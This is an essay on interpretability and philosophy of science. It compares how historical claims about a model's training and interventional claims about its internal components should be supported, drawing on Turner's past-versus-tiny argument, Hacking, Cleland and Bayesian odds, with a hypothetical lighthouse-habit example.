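# Evidential standards for claims about a model's training history and for claims based on intervening in the trained model

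## Two questions about a trained model

A neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, gets most of its behaviour from training, an automatic process that repeatedly adjusts the program's internal numbers as it works through examples. Nobody writes the behaviour in by hand, so when a trained model does something strange, researchers can ask what in its training caused the behaviour and which of its internal parts produce it now. Some researchers investigate the first question using training records, saved copies of the model and repeated training runs. Others investigate the second by changing something inside the finished model and observing what happens to the output. There is disagreement about whether both kinds of conclusion should have to meet the same standard of evidence. Philosophers of science have long had a similar argument about geologists and palaeontologists,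 who study past events, and chemists, who can repeat their experiments.

### What is inside a model, and how it got there

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network as layers of simple processing nodes called neurons, loosely modelled on those in a brain. The strength of a connection between two neurons is a weight, and a large model can have trillions of weights. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, distinguishes weights from activations, the values that flow through the network on a particular input. The weights stay fixed once the model is in use, but they produce different activations for a question about tides than for a question about tax.

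A component is any internal part of the model that a researcher can single out. It may be a neuron, an attention head (a unit that lets the model draw on other words in the text while it processes the current one), or a direction. A layer's activations at a given moment are a list of numbers, one per neuron, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern across the neurons, such as one activation rising a little while another falls twice as much, and a researcher can measure how strongly the pattern is present. Researchers suspect that some directions represent recognisable things, such as a text being in French.

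Training begins with random weights. The model makes a prediction, usually of the next word in some text, and an algorithm computes a loss, a number that is large when the prediction is bad. The algorithm then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols the update is

w ← w − η∇L(w)

where w stands for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for the direction in which the loss climbs fastest and η for the size of the step. After this long first stage developers usually add others, among them reinforcement learning. Here a person or a program scores the model's outputs, and the updates make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score is the reward, and it is only a number.

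A model's training history consists of the data, their order, the rewards and the updates that produced it. Developers often save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at particular points in training, but outsiders seldom see them. In a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, the researcher Naomi Saphra says that even companies that open up some of a model's internals rarely release checkpoints from the middle of training.

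### One habit, two claims

A hypothetical chat model keeps bringing up lighthouses. It tells a user who has lost a password that the reset link is a lighthouse in the fog, and it ends a soup recipe with an image of a lamp over dark water. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a similar, real habit to a reward.

One engineer concludes that a reward in training caused the model to mention lighthouses. She thinks the scoring rule was meant to favour vivid writing and gave slightly higher marks to answers with lighthouses in them. Her colleague has found a direction in the activations of a middle layer that grows strong just before the word "lighthouse" appears, and he concludes that this direction now produces the mentions. We will call her conclusion the historical claim and his the component claim.

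Both claims are causal. She claims that the finished model would mention lighthouses less if training had been the same except for that reward. He claims that the model mentions lighthouses less if someone removes the direction while it is answering. Neither claim implies the other. The reward might have caused the habit even though no single direction carries it, because the updates spread it over thousands of components. Or the direction might do what he says but come from sailing novels in the training text. In the Quanta Magazine interview, Saphra makes a similar distinction between how a model works and why it works that way. She says a researcher may find that increasing one neuron's activation makes the model produce more French and still not know why the model works as it does.

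Neither engineer can answer their question just by looking at the model. Philosophers call a thing observable if a person could, in good conditions, perceive it with the unaided senses, so planets are observable and proteins are not. An engineer can print the weights and read them, but has to infer what they mean, and that inference can go well or badly. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 the middle layers of three small language models as bare numbers. In all fifteen runs, Claude's answer included the attention head that Kundu's own measurements had identified as copying earlier text. But when asked what language the networks had learned from, Claude answered "English" all fifteen times, although one had trained on Python code and another on Japanese in Latin letters. In the earlier study that Kundu was replicating, GPT-6 Astra had named the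 language correctly in all six attempts, on different networks of the same general kind.

Scientific realism is the view that well-supported scientific claims about unobservable things are true or nearly true. Some opponents, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism*, extend that confidence only to what can be observed. This kind of doubt applies to both the reward's influence and the direction's influence, so it is not by itself a reason to treat the two engineers differently.

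However, the training run is over, and no one can go back and remove the reward from it. The engineer can retrain without the reward, but that makes a second model with its own history, and she has to argue from the second model to the first. Her colleague, by contrast, can make an intervention, a deliberate change to one variable to see what else changes, on the model that has the habit. He can subtract the direction, count the lighthouses, put the direction back, and repeat this on ten thousand questions. Some philosophers think that being able to manipulate a thing is itself a special reason to believe it exists.

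The value of that is less clear than it looks. Saphra points out that a neuron may interact strongly with the rest of a model, so that switching it off does damage for reasons the experimenter has not imagined. A model's training history can also be unusually well documented. A developer may have a record of the reward for every scored answer, though this record doesn't establish whether the rewards caused the behaviour being explained.

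### What "different standards" could mean

"Historical claims must meet a different standard" could mean that they must meet a different threshold of support. A laboratory with such a policy might announce that the direction produces the lighthouses once it is 80% sure, but withhold the claim about the reward until it is 95% sure. This is the most literal reading, and defending it requires explaining why a claim should need more support merely because it is about a past event.

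A much weaker reading is that the two claims call for different methods of gathering evidence. This is true, but it doesn't show that they need different standards of proof. The engineer checks the historical claim using logs, checkpoints and retraining, while her colleague checks the component claim using the model's activations. Similarly, a doctor uses a blood test for anaemia and an X-ray for a fracture without requiring more proof for one diagnosis than the other. The methods also overlap. Saphra's essay *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) argues for studying checkpoints from earlier in training rather than only the finished model, but she grants that causal claims require interventions and that even claims based on watching training may need experiments to confirm them.

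A single rule of evidence with a single threshold can also lead to unequal treatment of the two claims in practice, because investigators have better access to some facts than to others. A court may apply the same standard of proof to a theft caught on camera and a theft in the dark, but it will convict less often for thefts in the dark. Someone who saw only the verdicts might think the court had two standards.

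If historical claims are harder to support only because evidence about training is hard to get, better logs and more checkpoints will reduce the difficulty. Good enough records could eliminate it, or even make historical claims easier to support than claims based on intervention. If historical claims must instead meet a higher evidential threshold, that threshold will remain however good the records become.

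### Weighing evidence by odds

The idea of a single rule of evidence can be made exact. The University of Dundee's *Bayes' rule* states the rule in terms of odds: the odds on a hypothesis after the evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. Yudkowsky, So8res and Church (2016), in *Probability notation for Bayes' rule*, give it in symbols, for hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and a piece of evidence e:

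P(H₁) / P(H₂) × P(e | H₁) / P(e | H₂) = P(H₁ | e) / P(H₂ | e)

The upright bar means "given".

Let H₁ be the claim that the reward caused the lighthouse habit, and H₂ the claim that it did not. Suppose that nine out of ten suspicions of this kind come to nothing, so that the engineer starts with odds of 1:9. She then finds in the training records that the scoring rule gave answers with lighthouses higher marks than similar answers without them. Suppose further that she would find this 60% of the time if the reward was the cause and 3% of the time if it was not. The likelihood ratio is 60/3, or 20. Odds of 1:9 become 20:9, and the probability that the reward was the cause is 20/29, about 69%. (The step from odds to a percentage is legitimate because H₁ and H₂ cover every possibility between them. Set against one particular rival, such as the sailing novels, the same sum would only show which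 of the two was ahead.)

Now let H₁ be the component claim, and let the evidence be that lighthouses almost disappear when her colleague removes the direction. If the prior odds are again 1:9 and the ratio is again 20, the posterior probability is again 69%. The formula is the same whether the claim is about the past or the present. Harvard's *Bayes Theorem with Odds and LR's* applies it to whether a hundred patients with a tick bite and suspected Lyme disease currently have the disease, and forensic scientists apply it to who left a stain at the scene.

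Past and present claims may still differ in how easy they are to support, because the inputs must be estimated from evidence. To estimate the 3% figure for the historical claim, the engineer needs to know how often a scoring rule favours lighthouses when it is not the source of the habit. Her colleague needs to know how often removing an unrelated direction would also make lighthouses less frequent. He can find out by testing a few hundred such directions. She might want a set of models trained without the reward, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Repeating only the stage that used the reward would cost far less, though still more than his few hundred trials. So the past does seem to matter here, because it affects the cost of evidence, but it does not change the rule.

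The prior odds need the same care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a disease test that never misses a case and wrongly flags one healthy person in ten. Telling a patient who tests positive that the chance of disease is 90% would be a mistake, because the chance depends on how common the disease is. If the engineer had started from odds of 1:99, her ratio of 20 would have raised them only to 20:99, a probability of about 17%. A claim that one reward out of a hundred candidates is responsible has low prior odds. So does a claim that singles out one of a model's many directions, and it is not obvious which of the two engineers starts with lower odds.

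### When to act

Whether a probability of 69% is high enough to act on depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers of science discuss this under the name of inductive risk. In their stock example, people rightly want more assurance that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

Let p be the probability that the reward is to blame, and assume that a repair works if it is. Doing nothing risks a continuing fault, with probability p, and repairing risks wasted work, with probability 1 − p. Repair is the better bet when the odds, p to 1 − p, exceed the loss from wasted work divided by the loss from a continuing fault. If the engineer proposes only to remove the lighthouse bonus from the next scoring rule, wasted work might be half as bad as the fault, so she needs odds above 1:2, and her 20:9 is enough. If she proposes to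 withdraw the model and repeat months of training, and wasting that work would be ten times as bad as putting up with lighthouses, she needs odds above 10:1, so the same evidence for the same claim is not enough.

So thresholds for action can properly differ. They might even be higher for historical claims as a group if mistakes about training history tended to do more harm, and that harm would be the reason for the difference. Some philosophers would keep such thresholds out of science altogether. On their view, the engineer should report her 69% and leave the decision to whoever bears the consequences.

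### Repairs and audits

The two claims support different repairs. If the component claim is right, an engineer can change the model people are using now by subtracting the direction from its activations. This is a form of steering, which alters a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction, or its negative, while the model runs. Levine calls steering often brittle and unreliable. If the historical claim is right, the developer can keep the habit out of the next model by changing the reward. A developer who is wrong about the reward will pay for a new training run and get a model that still has the lighthouse habit. Saphra gives a broader reason to ask the historical question, which is that people need to know why a model works as it does to predict its future behaviour.

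An auditor checks a model or its developer against a set of requirements, and often has to judge the developer's explanations. Bengio and colleagues report that the public and policymakers know little about how most advanced models are built and tested. Many models are also closed, so outsiders can send them questions but cannot access the weights. An auditor in that position cannot examine either the present direction or the past reward, while the developer's own staff may be able to examine both. Suppose the auditor rejects the developer's account of the reward. If she objects that she has seen too little evidence, the developer can respond by opening the training records. If she holds that claims about the past need more support than claims about the present, the same records may not persuade her, and the developer is entitled to ask her why.

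## The argument that past causes are harder to establish than present parts

One answer open to that auditor comes from Derek Turner, a philosopher who writes mainly about palaeontology. In *The past vs. the tiny* (2004), Turner argues that the usual arguments for scientific realism give less support to realism about past things, such as dinosaurs, than to realism about tiny things, such as electrons. We can't observe either kind, because electrons are too small and dinosaurs no longer exist. Philosophers of science had taken most of their examples from physics, so readers could easily assume that a defence of realism about electrons covered everything else as well.

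### Unifiers and producers

Scientists often believe in something they cannot see because it unifies phenomena, meaning that it gives one explanation for many observations that otherwise look unrelated. If large reptiles once lived in what is now Montana, that explains the bones, footprints and eggshells in the rock there. Electrons likewise explain static shocks, chemical bonds and the picture on an old television. But physicists can also use a beam of electrons to produce an effect that did not exist before. Turner calls a thing that scientists can use in this way a producer. These dinosaurs are not producers, because they no longer exist for scientists to use.

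The argument then runs as follows:

1. Some things are unobservable because they are tiny, and others because they are past.
2. The usual arguments for believing in unobservable things appeal to the use that scientists make of them.
3. Scientists can use tiny things both to unify phenomena and as tools for producing new ones.
4. Scientists can use past things only to unify phenomena.
5. The usual arguments give more support to things that scientists can use in both ways.
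6. So the usual arguments support belief in tiny things more strongly than belief in past things.

The conclusion is only comparative, and Turner does not doubt that there were dinosaurs. The argument depends mostly on step 5, the claim that producing a new effect counts for more than explaining an old one. Control is a better reason to accept this claim than novelty. If an effect comes and goes as a physicist switches the beam on and off, coincidence becomes a worse explanation with every trial, but a palaeontologist cannot take the animal away and check whether the footprints would still be there. The argument from novelty is that an explanation may fit the known facts because its author made it fit, whereas a new effect could show that it is wrong. But a newly discovered fossil bed can test a hypothesis about dinosaurs in the same way.

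The odds form of Bayes' rule shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a hypothesis about the past starts at odds of 1:9 and that three independent traces (present features that carry information about a past event) survive. If each trace is twice as probable when the hypothesis is true as when it is false, a likelihood ratio of 2, the odds become 8:9, or a probability of about 47%. Now suppose that a hypothesis about something tiny starts at the same odds, and an experimenter runs ten independent trials, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. The odds are multiplied by 2¹⁰ and become 1,024:9, or a probability of about 99%. The second probability is higher because the experimenter could collect more evidence of the same strength. However, ten trials with the same faulty instrument would not be independent, and a single trace with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 would raise the odds nearly as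 much as all ten trials.

### Three arguments for realism

Ian Hacking's argument for believing in electrons grew out of an experiment that looked for quarks, particles with a fraction of the electron's charge, on a ball of niobium. To change the ball's charge, the physicists sprayed it with electrons or with positrons, the electron's positively charged counterparts. Iseda's *Did Hacking Convert?* gives the slogan that made Hacking's view famous: "if you can spray them, then they are real". The physicists took electrons for granted and used them to study something else. As Miller's *What is Hacking's Argument for Entity Realism?* (2016) summarizes the argument, carefully manipulating an entity to study other phenomena is what makes the case for believing it is real.

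A palaeontologist can saw a fossil leg bone in half, but the bone exists now, and the animal it came from can't be used as a tool. Taken literally, then, Hacking's argument gives no support to claims about past things, whereas Turner claims only that they get less support. Turner reaches this difference of degree by treating the argument as abductive, an inference to the best explanation, in which the existence of electrons best explains why spraying them works. On this reading, the palaeontologist can argue in the same general way from bones to animals but lacks the most impressive kind of evidence, an effect produced at will. Miller finds five possible readings of Hacking, one of which is a "no-miracle" argument of roughly this sort. Another is that Hacking offers no argument, in which case he gives electrons no support that dinosaurs lack.

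Michael Devitt's basic abductive argument, from the book *Realism and Truth*, seems much more favorable to claims about the past. Devitt reasons that we can explain how observable things behave if we suppose that the unobservable things of science exist, and that we could not explain it otherwise. This argument needs no premise about manipulation, so it appears to support belief in the dinosaurs of Montana as well as it supports belief in electrons. Turner replies that the explained phenomena differ in the two cases. Those for electrons include effects that experimenters produced by using electrons, while those for a dinosaur include only what happened to survive and be found. Devitt's argument is therefore somewhat weaker for the past but still has considerable force. Someone already convinced by the bones, footprints and eggshells may reasonably wonder how much an extra kind of evidence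 would have added.

Richard Boyd argues from the success of science as a whole. His argument is one of several that philosophers call no-miracles arguments. The University of Turku's *Realism in Philosophy of Science vs. Realism in Philosophy of History* says these arguments share the idea that it would be a miracle if successful theories were not tracking the truth. Boyd focuses on method, where scientists rely heavily on theories they already accept to build instruments, choose controls and decide which hypotheses to test. These methods keep giving reliable results, and Boyd thinks the best explanation is that the theories are at least approximately true.

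Boyd's argument supports a theory only in proportion to the success the theory helps explain. Theories about electrons help scientists build instruments that work by means of electrons, but theories about past things cannot contribute in that way, because no instrument works by means of a past thing. For example, a machine that dates volcanic rock works by sorting atoms, so its reliability is evidence for physicists' theories about atoms, not geologists' theories about the volcano. Turner later added that successful predictions of new phenomena are rarer in historical science than in experimental science, which would leave Boyd with less success to explain.

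These arguments assume that if something explains what we observe, that is a good reason to believe in it. Saatsi (2005) argues that neither the success of science in general nor particular explanations give realists the justification they need. If that is right, Devitt's and Boyd's arguments fail for both electrons and dinosaurs, and the remaining difference between the past and the tiny depends on Hacking's argument. Saatsi still thinks that a closer look at particular inferences can justify belief in many unobservable things. Turner's question would also be better answered by judging each inference separately than by judging historical science as a whole, since some inferences about the past are much better than others.

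In *Manipulation matters*, a chapter of a later book, Turner states the thesis more exactly. Minimal epistemic realism about a kind of unobservable thing is the view that scientific knowledge of that kind of thing is possible. Turner holds that the standard arguments support this view less well for past things than for tiny things. It does not follow that every claim about the past has less support than every claim about something tiny.

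### The two asymmetries

Turner's later book, *Making Prehistory* (2007), keeps the contrast between unifiers and producers but starts from two differences between the past and the tiny that Turner describes as boring and obvious. One, the asymmetry of manipulability, is that we can use technology to change things at the microphysical scale but cannot change the past. Particle accelerators make subatomic particles collide, and genetic engineers alter molecules, but nobody can move the asteroid that struck the Earth at the end of the Cretaceous.

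The second difference, the role asymmetry of background theories, concerns the theories scientists take for granted while they investigate something else. In historical science, these theories often describe how evidence disappeared. Turner compares these processes to a criminal removing clues from the scene. Fossilisation, for example, destroys so much that Turner expected the colours of the dinosaurs to remain unknown forever, although palaeontologists have since recovered some of them. In experimental science, background theories more often suggest how to make new evidence. Optics led to better microscopes and telescopes, and quantum theory allows physicists to build accelerators for new experiments.

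Together, the asymmetries produce what philosophers call underdetermination, in which the evidence supports rival hypotheses equally well. Turner is concerned with local cases, in which two particular accounts of one past event fit all the surviving evidence and are equally simple and plausible. An experimenter can try to set up a situation in which two rival hypotheses predict different results, but a palaeontologist has to hope that some trace will favour one of them, and may have good reason to believe that any such trace disappeared long ago.

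The review of *Making Prehistory* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews accepts this difference but suggests that Turner may overstate it. The reviewer argues that computer simulations can supply plausible information about past processes. The reviewer also argues that an experiment on something tiny can decide between competing theories only if scientists also consider theoretical virtues such as simplicity, which they can equally consider when the theories concern the past. This second objection seems to me less damaging, because Turner's difficult cases are those in which the competing theories already match in these virtues. In that situation, an experimenter can still gather more evidence.

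The asymmetry of manipulability applies in full to the engineer who blames a reward for the lighthouses, because her training run is over and she can no longer intervene in it. The role asymmetry applies much less to her claim if her laboratory kept good records, so the developer partly controls how much evidence survives training.

### Disadvantage without lower status

Turner's argument partly concerns prestige. Palaeontologists have long been compared unfavourably with experimenters, and *Making Prehistory* repeats a remark by the physicist Luis Alvarez that they are "more like stamp collectors". Alvarez himself had helped to formulate the hypothesis that an asteroid caused the end-Cretaceous extinction. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould replied to such contempt by arguing that historical and experimental scientists use different methods but produce equally good knowledge. Turner sums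 up Gould's position as "Different Methods, Epistemic Equality" and rejects it in favour of "Epistemic Disadvantage, Equal Scientific Status".

Turner's slogan means that people who study the past really are worse placed to gain knowledge, but that this is no reason to think less of their work. Similarly, a distance runner on steep, treacherous ground may finish well behind a rival on a smooth track, perhaps one with a moving walkway, and still deserve great admiration. Turner also thinks that admitting the disadvantage makes recent geology and palaeontology easier to understand. For example, scientists cannot experiment on an ancient climate, so they run numerical models of it and vary the conditions in the model.

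Turner's argument gives the auditor a reason to expect that fewer historical claims will reach whatever level of support she requires, but no reason to set that level higher for them. The rest of his position also supports using the same standard. According to the Notre Dame reviewer, Turner accepts a principle of parity, on which the same methods of confirmation apply to claims about observable and unobservable things. He counts both dinosaurs and electrons as unobservable, so the principle should cover claims about both.

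### The natural historical attitude

In *Making Prehistory*, Turner recommends suspending judgement between realism and social constructivism about the past, and he calls himself neither a realist nor an anti-realist. Realists hold that events in prehistory happened independently of what anyone now thinks, while social constructivists hold that scientists in some sense make the facts they report. Turner calls his position the natural historical attitude, after Arthur Fine's "natural ontological attitude". In the chapter on constructivism, he compares this position to that of a religious sceptic who admits that the Christian stories might be true but sees no good reason to think they are.

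The reasoning is a special case of the role asymmetry. Our best theories describe which kinds of information survive from the past, and those kinds do not include information about whether an event happened independently of minds. So neither traces nor the arguments for realism can show whether it did. In *The natural historical attitude*, Turner calls Devitt's argument irrelevant here, because explaining footprints by dinosaurs does not show whether the dinosaurs depended on our thinking.

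Someone who adopts this kind of agnosticism can still claim ordinary historical knowledge, such as that dinosaurs existed and that ice once covered much of the northern hemisphere. Turner objects that a rival view, Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, is too sceptical. Van Fraassen restricts knowledge to what we can observe, so if prehistoric animals are unobservable, we can have no knowledge of them. The reviewer replies that they may well be observable in the relevant sense, since a person standing in the right place at the right time would have seen one, while nobody could see an electron from anywhere. But the two asymmetries hold whether or not dinosaurs count as observable, because they concern what scientists can do now.

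The reviewer also raises a more serious difficulty. Turner's case for the disadvantage relies on there being facts about the past whose evidence is gone, such as the colour of a dinosaur. If scientists construct the past, it is hard to see how there could be such facts. An agnostic about construction should therefore be unsure whether there are any, and Turner plainly isn't. The asymmetries make better sense to someone who is a realist at least about these facts. For the argument about standards of evidence, a reader can keep the asymmetries and drop the agnosticism, because two engineers who disagree about whether a reward affected a model both assume that it either did or did not.

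### Neither past nor tiny, or both

Christián Carman replied to the 2004 paper in a comment, *The electrons of the dinosaurs and the center of the Earth* (2005). Its title contains two counterexamples to dividing unobservable things into the tiny and the past. The electrons in a dinosaur's body were tiny and are now past, so the categories overlap. The centre of the Earth is unobserved but neither tiny nor past, so the categories do not cover everything unobservable. Carman offers this as an amplification of Turner's proposal, not a refutation. Other philosophers have used a broader category from the start. Chakravartty (2016) notes that Kyle Stanford prefers to speak of an "inaccessible domain of nature", which includes things that are distant in space or time, rare, or otherwise hard to investigate.

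The overlap is more damaging than it first appears. The Notre Dame reviewer considers a short-lived lepton, a particle in the same family as the electron, that physicists posit to explain a past event. Physicists can manipulate leptons, but nobody manipulated that one, and it no longer exists. So "electrons are producers" is true of electrons as a kind but false of a great many individual electrons. Hacking's argument supports the claim that electrons exist much more directly than it supports a claim about what a particular electron did in the past.

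Turner's argument depends on the distinction between what an investigator can manipulate and what she cannot, which only partly coincides with the distinction between present and past. This also applies to trained models. If the second engineer says that his direction produced a lighthouse in an answer a user received last week, his claim is about the past. He can run the same question through the same weights, with and without the direction, but he will get new answers. The first engineer can put a reward of the same kind into a new training run, while a palaeontologist can do nothing similar with a *Tyrannosaurus*. An outsider without access to a closed model's weights cannot manipulate the direction even though it exists now, just as a geologist cannot manipulate the centre of the Earth.

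Carman also argues that realism about the past is in one respect less problematic. *Paleontology's chimeras*, another chapter of Turner's book, sets out the reasoning, which Carman took from the philosopher Rom Harré. We can observe many things that resemble past things. Living birds and mammals can serve as models for how a dinosaur's body worked, and present-day hunting and gathering societies have served as models for the social life of our Pleistocene ancestors. In contrast, the particles of quantum theory resemble nothing in ordinary life. Observable analogues limit the hypotheses a scientist needs to take seriously, which reduces underdetermination.

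Turner replies in *Misleading observable analogues in paleontology* (2005) that these analogues can help, but have also led scientists into mistakes about ancient organisms by making the past look more like the present than it was. An analogue helps only if it resembles the past thing in the respect under investigation, and with an extinct animal, scientists often don't know whether it does. Analogues can raise the prior odds of a historical hypothesis, but a misleading one raises them without justification. So Carman has found a real advantage for claims about the past, but its size depends on the case. For example, a second training run from the same code is a much closer analogue of the first than a chicken is of a dinosaur.

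### Making new evidence about old events

Ben Jeffares, another philosopher of science, objects that Turner mischaracterises the historical sciences. Jeffares had earlier emphasised how much inferences about the past depend on generalisations, as Turner (2013) acknowledges in *Historical geology*. Present-day experiments can produce a generalisation that may then let scientists use an old object as new evidence.

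In one case from *Historical geology*, researchers had living birds run through mud and studied the tracks to learn how stride length relates to running speed. A palaeontologist can use this kind of relation to estimate an animal's speed from its fossil trackway. The same trackway now supports a conclusion that it did not support before. Turner said that background theories increase the supply of evidence in experimental science, and here one has done so in a historical science. Other researchers have built models of the crests of duckbilled dinosaurs to study their acoustics. Richard Lenski and colleagues have let several populations of the bacterium *E. coli* evolve in the laboratory to investigate whether evolution would take a different course if it started again.

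Simulations are weaker evidence. Some geologists think that ice once covered nearly the whole Earth, and a climate simulation in 2000 showed that such a freeze could have left a belt of open water near the equator where life might have survived. This removes an objection to the hypothesis but doesn't show that the open water existed.

Turner uses these cases to criticise Carol Cleland, who defends historical science as the equal of experimental science by describing a method of its own. They also count against the sharper contrast in *Making Prehistory*, where background theories in historical science mostly describe how evidence is lost, while those in experimental science mostly suggest ways to get more. Only part of that contrast survives. Better generalisations can help historical scientists extract more from the traces they have, sometimes far more than anyone expected, but not when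 every relevant trace is gone. For example, no experiment with birds will recover the speed of an animal whose tracks have worn away.

### What manipulation leaves open

People can manipulate something successfully while being badly wrong about what it is. In the 1770s Joseph Priestley could make a gas in which candles burned brightly and mice lived longer than in ordinary air. He called it "dephlogisticated air" because he thought that burning things released a substance called phlogiston and that this gas could absorb an unusual amount of it. The gas was oxygen, and phlogiston does not exist. Priestley's success with the gas was good evidence that he had found something real, but poor evidence for his account of what it was.

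Hacking would not have been troubled by this, because he meant his realism about entities to stand without realism about the theories that describe them. But the same point limits what Turner can conclude from manipulation. If being able to spray particles supports only the claim that they exist, then claims about tiny things have an advantage over claims about the past on questions of existence, though not necessarily on questions about what a thing is like or what it caused.

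Hacking's later work makes the advantage even less certain. In a 1992 passage quoted by Iseda, Hacking describes how scientists invent devices that create phenomena and develop theories true to those phenomena, until there is a "tailor-made fit" between ideas, apparatus and observations. If experimenters have adjusted all three to fit one another, the agreement among them is weaker evidence that the theory holds outside the laboratory. Palaeontologists do not create the footprints they study, although they can misread or overlook them.

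The two engineers disagree about causes. They seldom dispute that the reward and the direction exist, since the training log records the reward and anyone can compute the direction from the activations. The second engineer's repeated trials support a causal claim only as well as he can justify the assumption that removing the direction changes nothing else that matters.

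## Whether surviving traces put historical claims on an equal footing

Every experimenter faces the second engineer's problem, because something other than her change may have produced the result. Carol Cleland, a philosopher of science, starts from this problem in defending the historical sciences. She says experimenters put much of their effort into ruling out such other causes. Geologists and palaeontologists cannot experiment on the past, but they can draw on the many traces that past events leave behind. Her opponents include Henry Gee, an editor at the journal *Nature*, who wrote that historical hypotheses "can never be tested by experiment, and so they are unscientific".

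### Two ways to test a hypothesis

Cleland (2002), in *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science*, describes how a scientist in an idealised laboratory tests a regularity of the form "whenever condition C holds, effect E follows". The scientist produces C and looks for E. If E doesn't appear, she need not give up the hypothesis, since a faulty sensor could have hidden the effect. She repeats C while changing the other conditions to guard against a false negative. If E does appear, she guards against a false positive by varying the other conditions and by removing C to see whether E happens without it.

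All this requires a series of experiments, each designed in the light of the last, so manipulation is a much smaller advantage to someone who has to choose every experiment in advance. In 1976 the Viking landers tested Martian soil for microbes. One experiment added a nutrient labelled with radioactive carbon, and the soil gave off radioactive carbon dioxide, as soil containing microbes does on Earth. Heating the soil to 160°C for three hours stopped the reaction, which also suggested life. But a second dose of nutrient several days later produced no new burst, and some of the earlier gas began to disappear. Nobody had foreseen this, and the landers could not carry out the further experiments that might have explained it. Most scientists came to favour a chemical explanation, though Cleland reports that two of the original investigators still insisted they had found life.

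Historical scientists usually want to explain one particular event. They begin with puzzling traces, propose rival hypotheses that would each give the traces a common cause, and then look for a further trace that one hypothesis explains better than the others. Cleland calls such a trace a smoking gun. In 1912, Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had drifted apart, which explained why the coasts of Africa and South America fit together. Other geologists held that the Earth's crust moved only up and down as the planet cooled and shrank. Half a century later, geologists found symmetrical bands of alternating magnetism on either side of the Mid-Atlantic Ridge. New sea floor moving away from the ridge would explain the bands, but a shrinking Earth would not.

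In Bayesian terms, a smoking gun is a trace with a large likelihood ratio between the hypotheses under discussion. Such a trace can strongly favor one of these hypotheses even if all of them are wrong, and Cleland (2011), in *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science*, grants that the correct hypothesis may never occur to anybody. The first engineer might find a training record that fits the reward explanation much better than the sailing-novel explanation, and the real cause could still be something else.

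When historical scientists run laboratory experiments, they often test something other than the historical claim itself. In 1953 Stanley Miller and Harold Urey passed electrical discharges through a mixture of methane, hydrogen, ammonia and water, and obtained amino acids, which are building blocks of life. Cleland points out that the experiment tested only whether those conditions can produce amino acids, although many people took it as a test of the hypothesis that life began in a "primordial soup". Cleland adds that scientists now doubt that the early atmosphere contained much methane or ammonia. How far such an experiment supports a claim about the past depends on how closely its conditions match the original ones.

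### The asymmetry of overdetermination

Suppose that a baseball breaks a bedroom window. Dozens of pieces of glass land on both sides of the frame, and the ball comes to rest on the floor. Someone who arrives later doesn't need every piece to work out that the window broke, because a few from different places will do. The philosopher David Lewis called this feature of the world the asymmetry of overdetermination. An event typically leaves many separate collections of traces, any one of which is enough, given the laws of nature, to establish that the event happened. In symbols, let E be the event, L the laws of nature and T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ the separate collections. Then, for each collection taken alone,

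P(E | Tᵢ, L) = 1

By contrast, an earlier event rarely guarantees a later one on its own. A short circuit can start a house fire only if there is something to burn and no sprinkler puts the fire out. This is why preventing a crime is easier than concealing one. The criminal can prevent it by not firing the gun, but to conceal it he has to remove each footprint, fingerprint and flake of skin separately.

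Cleland traces the asymmetry to two well-supported facts of physics. Physical systems tend to become less ordered, and waves spread outwards from their source. Cleland's *Differences in the methodology and justification of the field sciences* gives the example of volcanoes. Geologists can infer from a small part of the debris that there was a huge eruption 2.1 million years ago at what is now Yellowstone, but they have great difficulty predicting the next eruption of Vesuvius.

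Cleland's argument for equality follows from this. Historical scientists reason from effects back to causes, and can expect a surplus of evidence to exist, though they have to find it. Experimenters reason from causes forward to effects, and have to control for the other conditions on which the effect depends. Each group has adapted its methods to the information available to it, so neither is more rational or objective. In the 2011 paper she even suggests that historical scientists seem to be better placed.

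The premise is less secure than the broken-window example suggests. *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* argues that Lewis's use of the asymmetry to explain why later events depend on earlier ones, and not the reverse, fails in many ordinary cases involving irreversible processes. Cleland's argument can survive without Lewis's version, because she allows that each collection of traces may only make the event highly probable. But she leaves the details of this weaker version to later work. Without them, the asymmetry gives a general reason to expect evidence about the past but no way to determine how strong that evidence will be in a particular case.

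Elliott Sober, another philosopher, questions whether puzzling traces justify inferring a common cause. Bread prices in Britain and sea levels in Venice have both risen over the past two centuries, but the two are unrelated. Sober therefore thinks that scientists should not prefer a common cause until they have information about the particular case. Cleland replies that it is not improbable for two quantities to rise over the same period, so this was never a puzzling trace. She prefers common causes only for associations that would otherwise be very unlikely, and only until there is evidence against them. Palaeontologists studying the end-Permian mass extinction, about 250 million years ago, for example, stopped looking for a single cause of a single event when better dating revealed two extinctions some 10 million years apart.

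### The asteroid

Cleland's main example is the extinction that killed the dinosaurs. Before 1980, palaeontologists seriously considered many explanations, including a pandemic, climate change, a nearby exploding star, volcanoes and a meteorite impact. The evidence did not strongly favour any of them, and most palaeontologists suspected that nobody would ever know the cause.

The geologist Walter Alvarez wanted to find out how long a thin layer of clay at the end of the Cretaceous had taken to form. His father Luis suggested measuring its iridium, a metal that meteoritic dust supplies at a known, steady rate. They found about thirty times as much iridium in the clay as in the limestone on either side. The Earth's crust contains very little iridium, because most of it sank while the planet was forming, but the mantle and many asteroids and comets contain more. The discovery therefore left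 two serious explanations, an impact and volcanoes that had brought up material from the mantle. The volcanic explanation was plausible because huge eruptions had taken place in India at about the right time.

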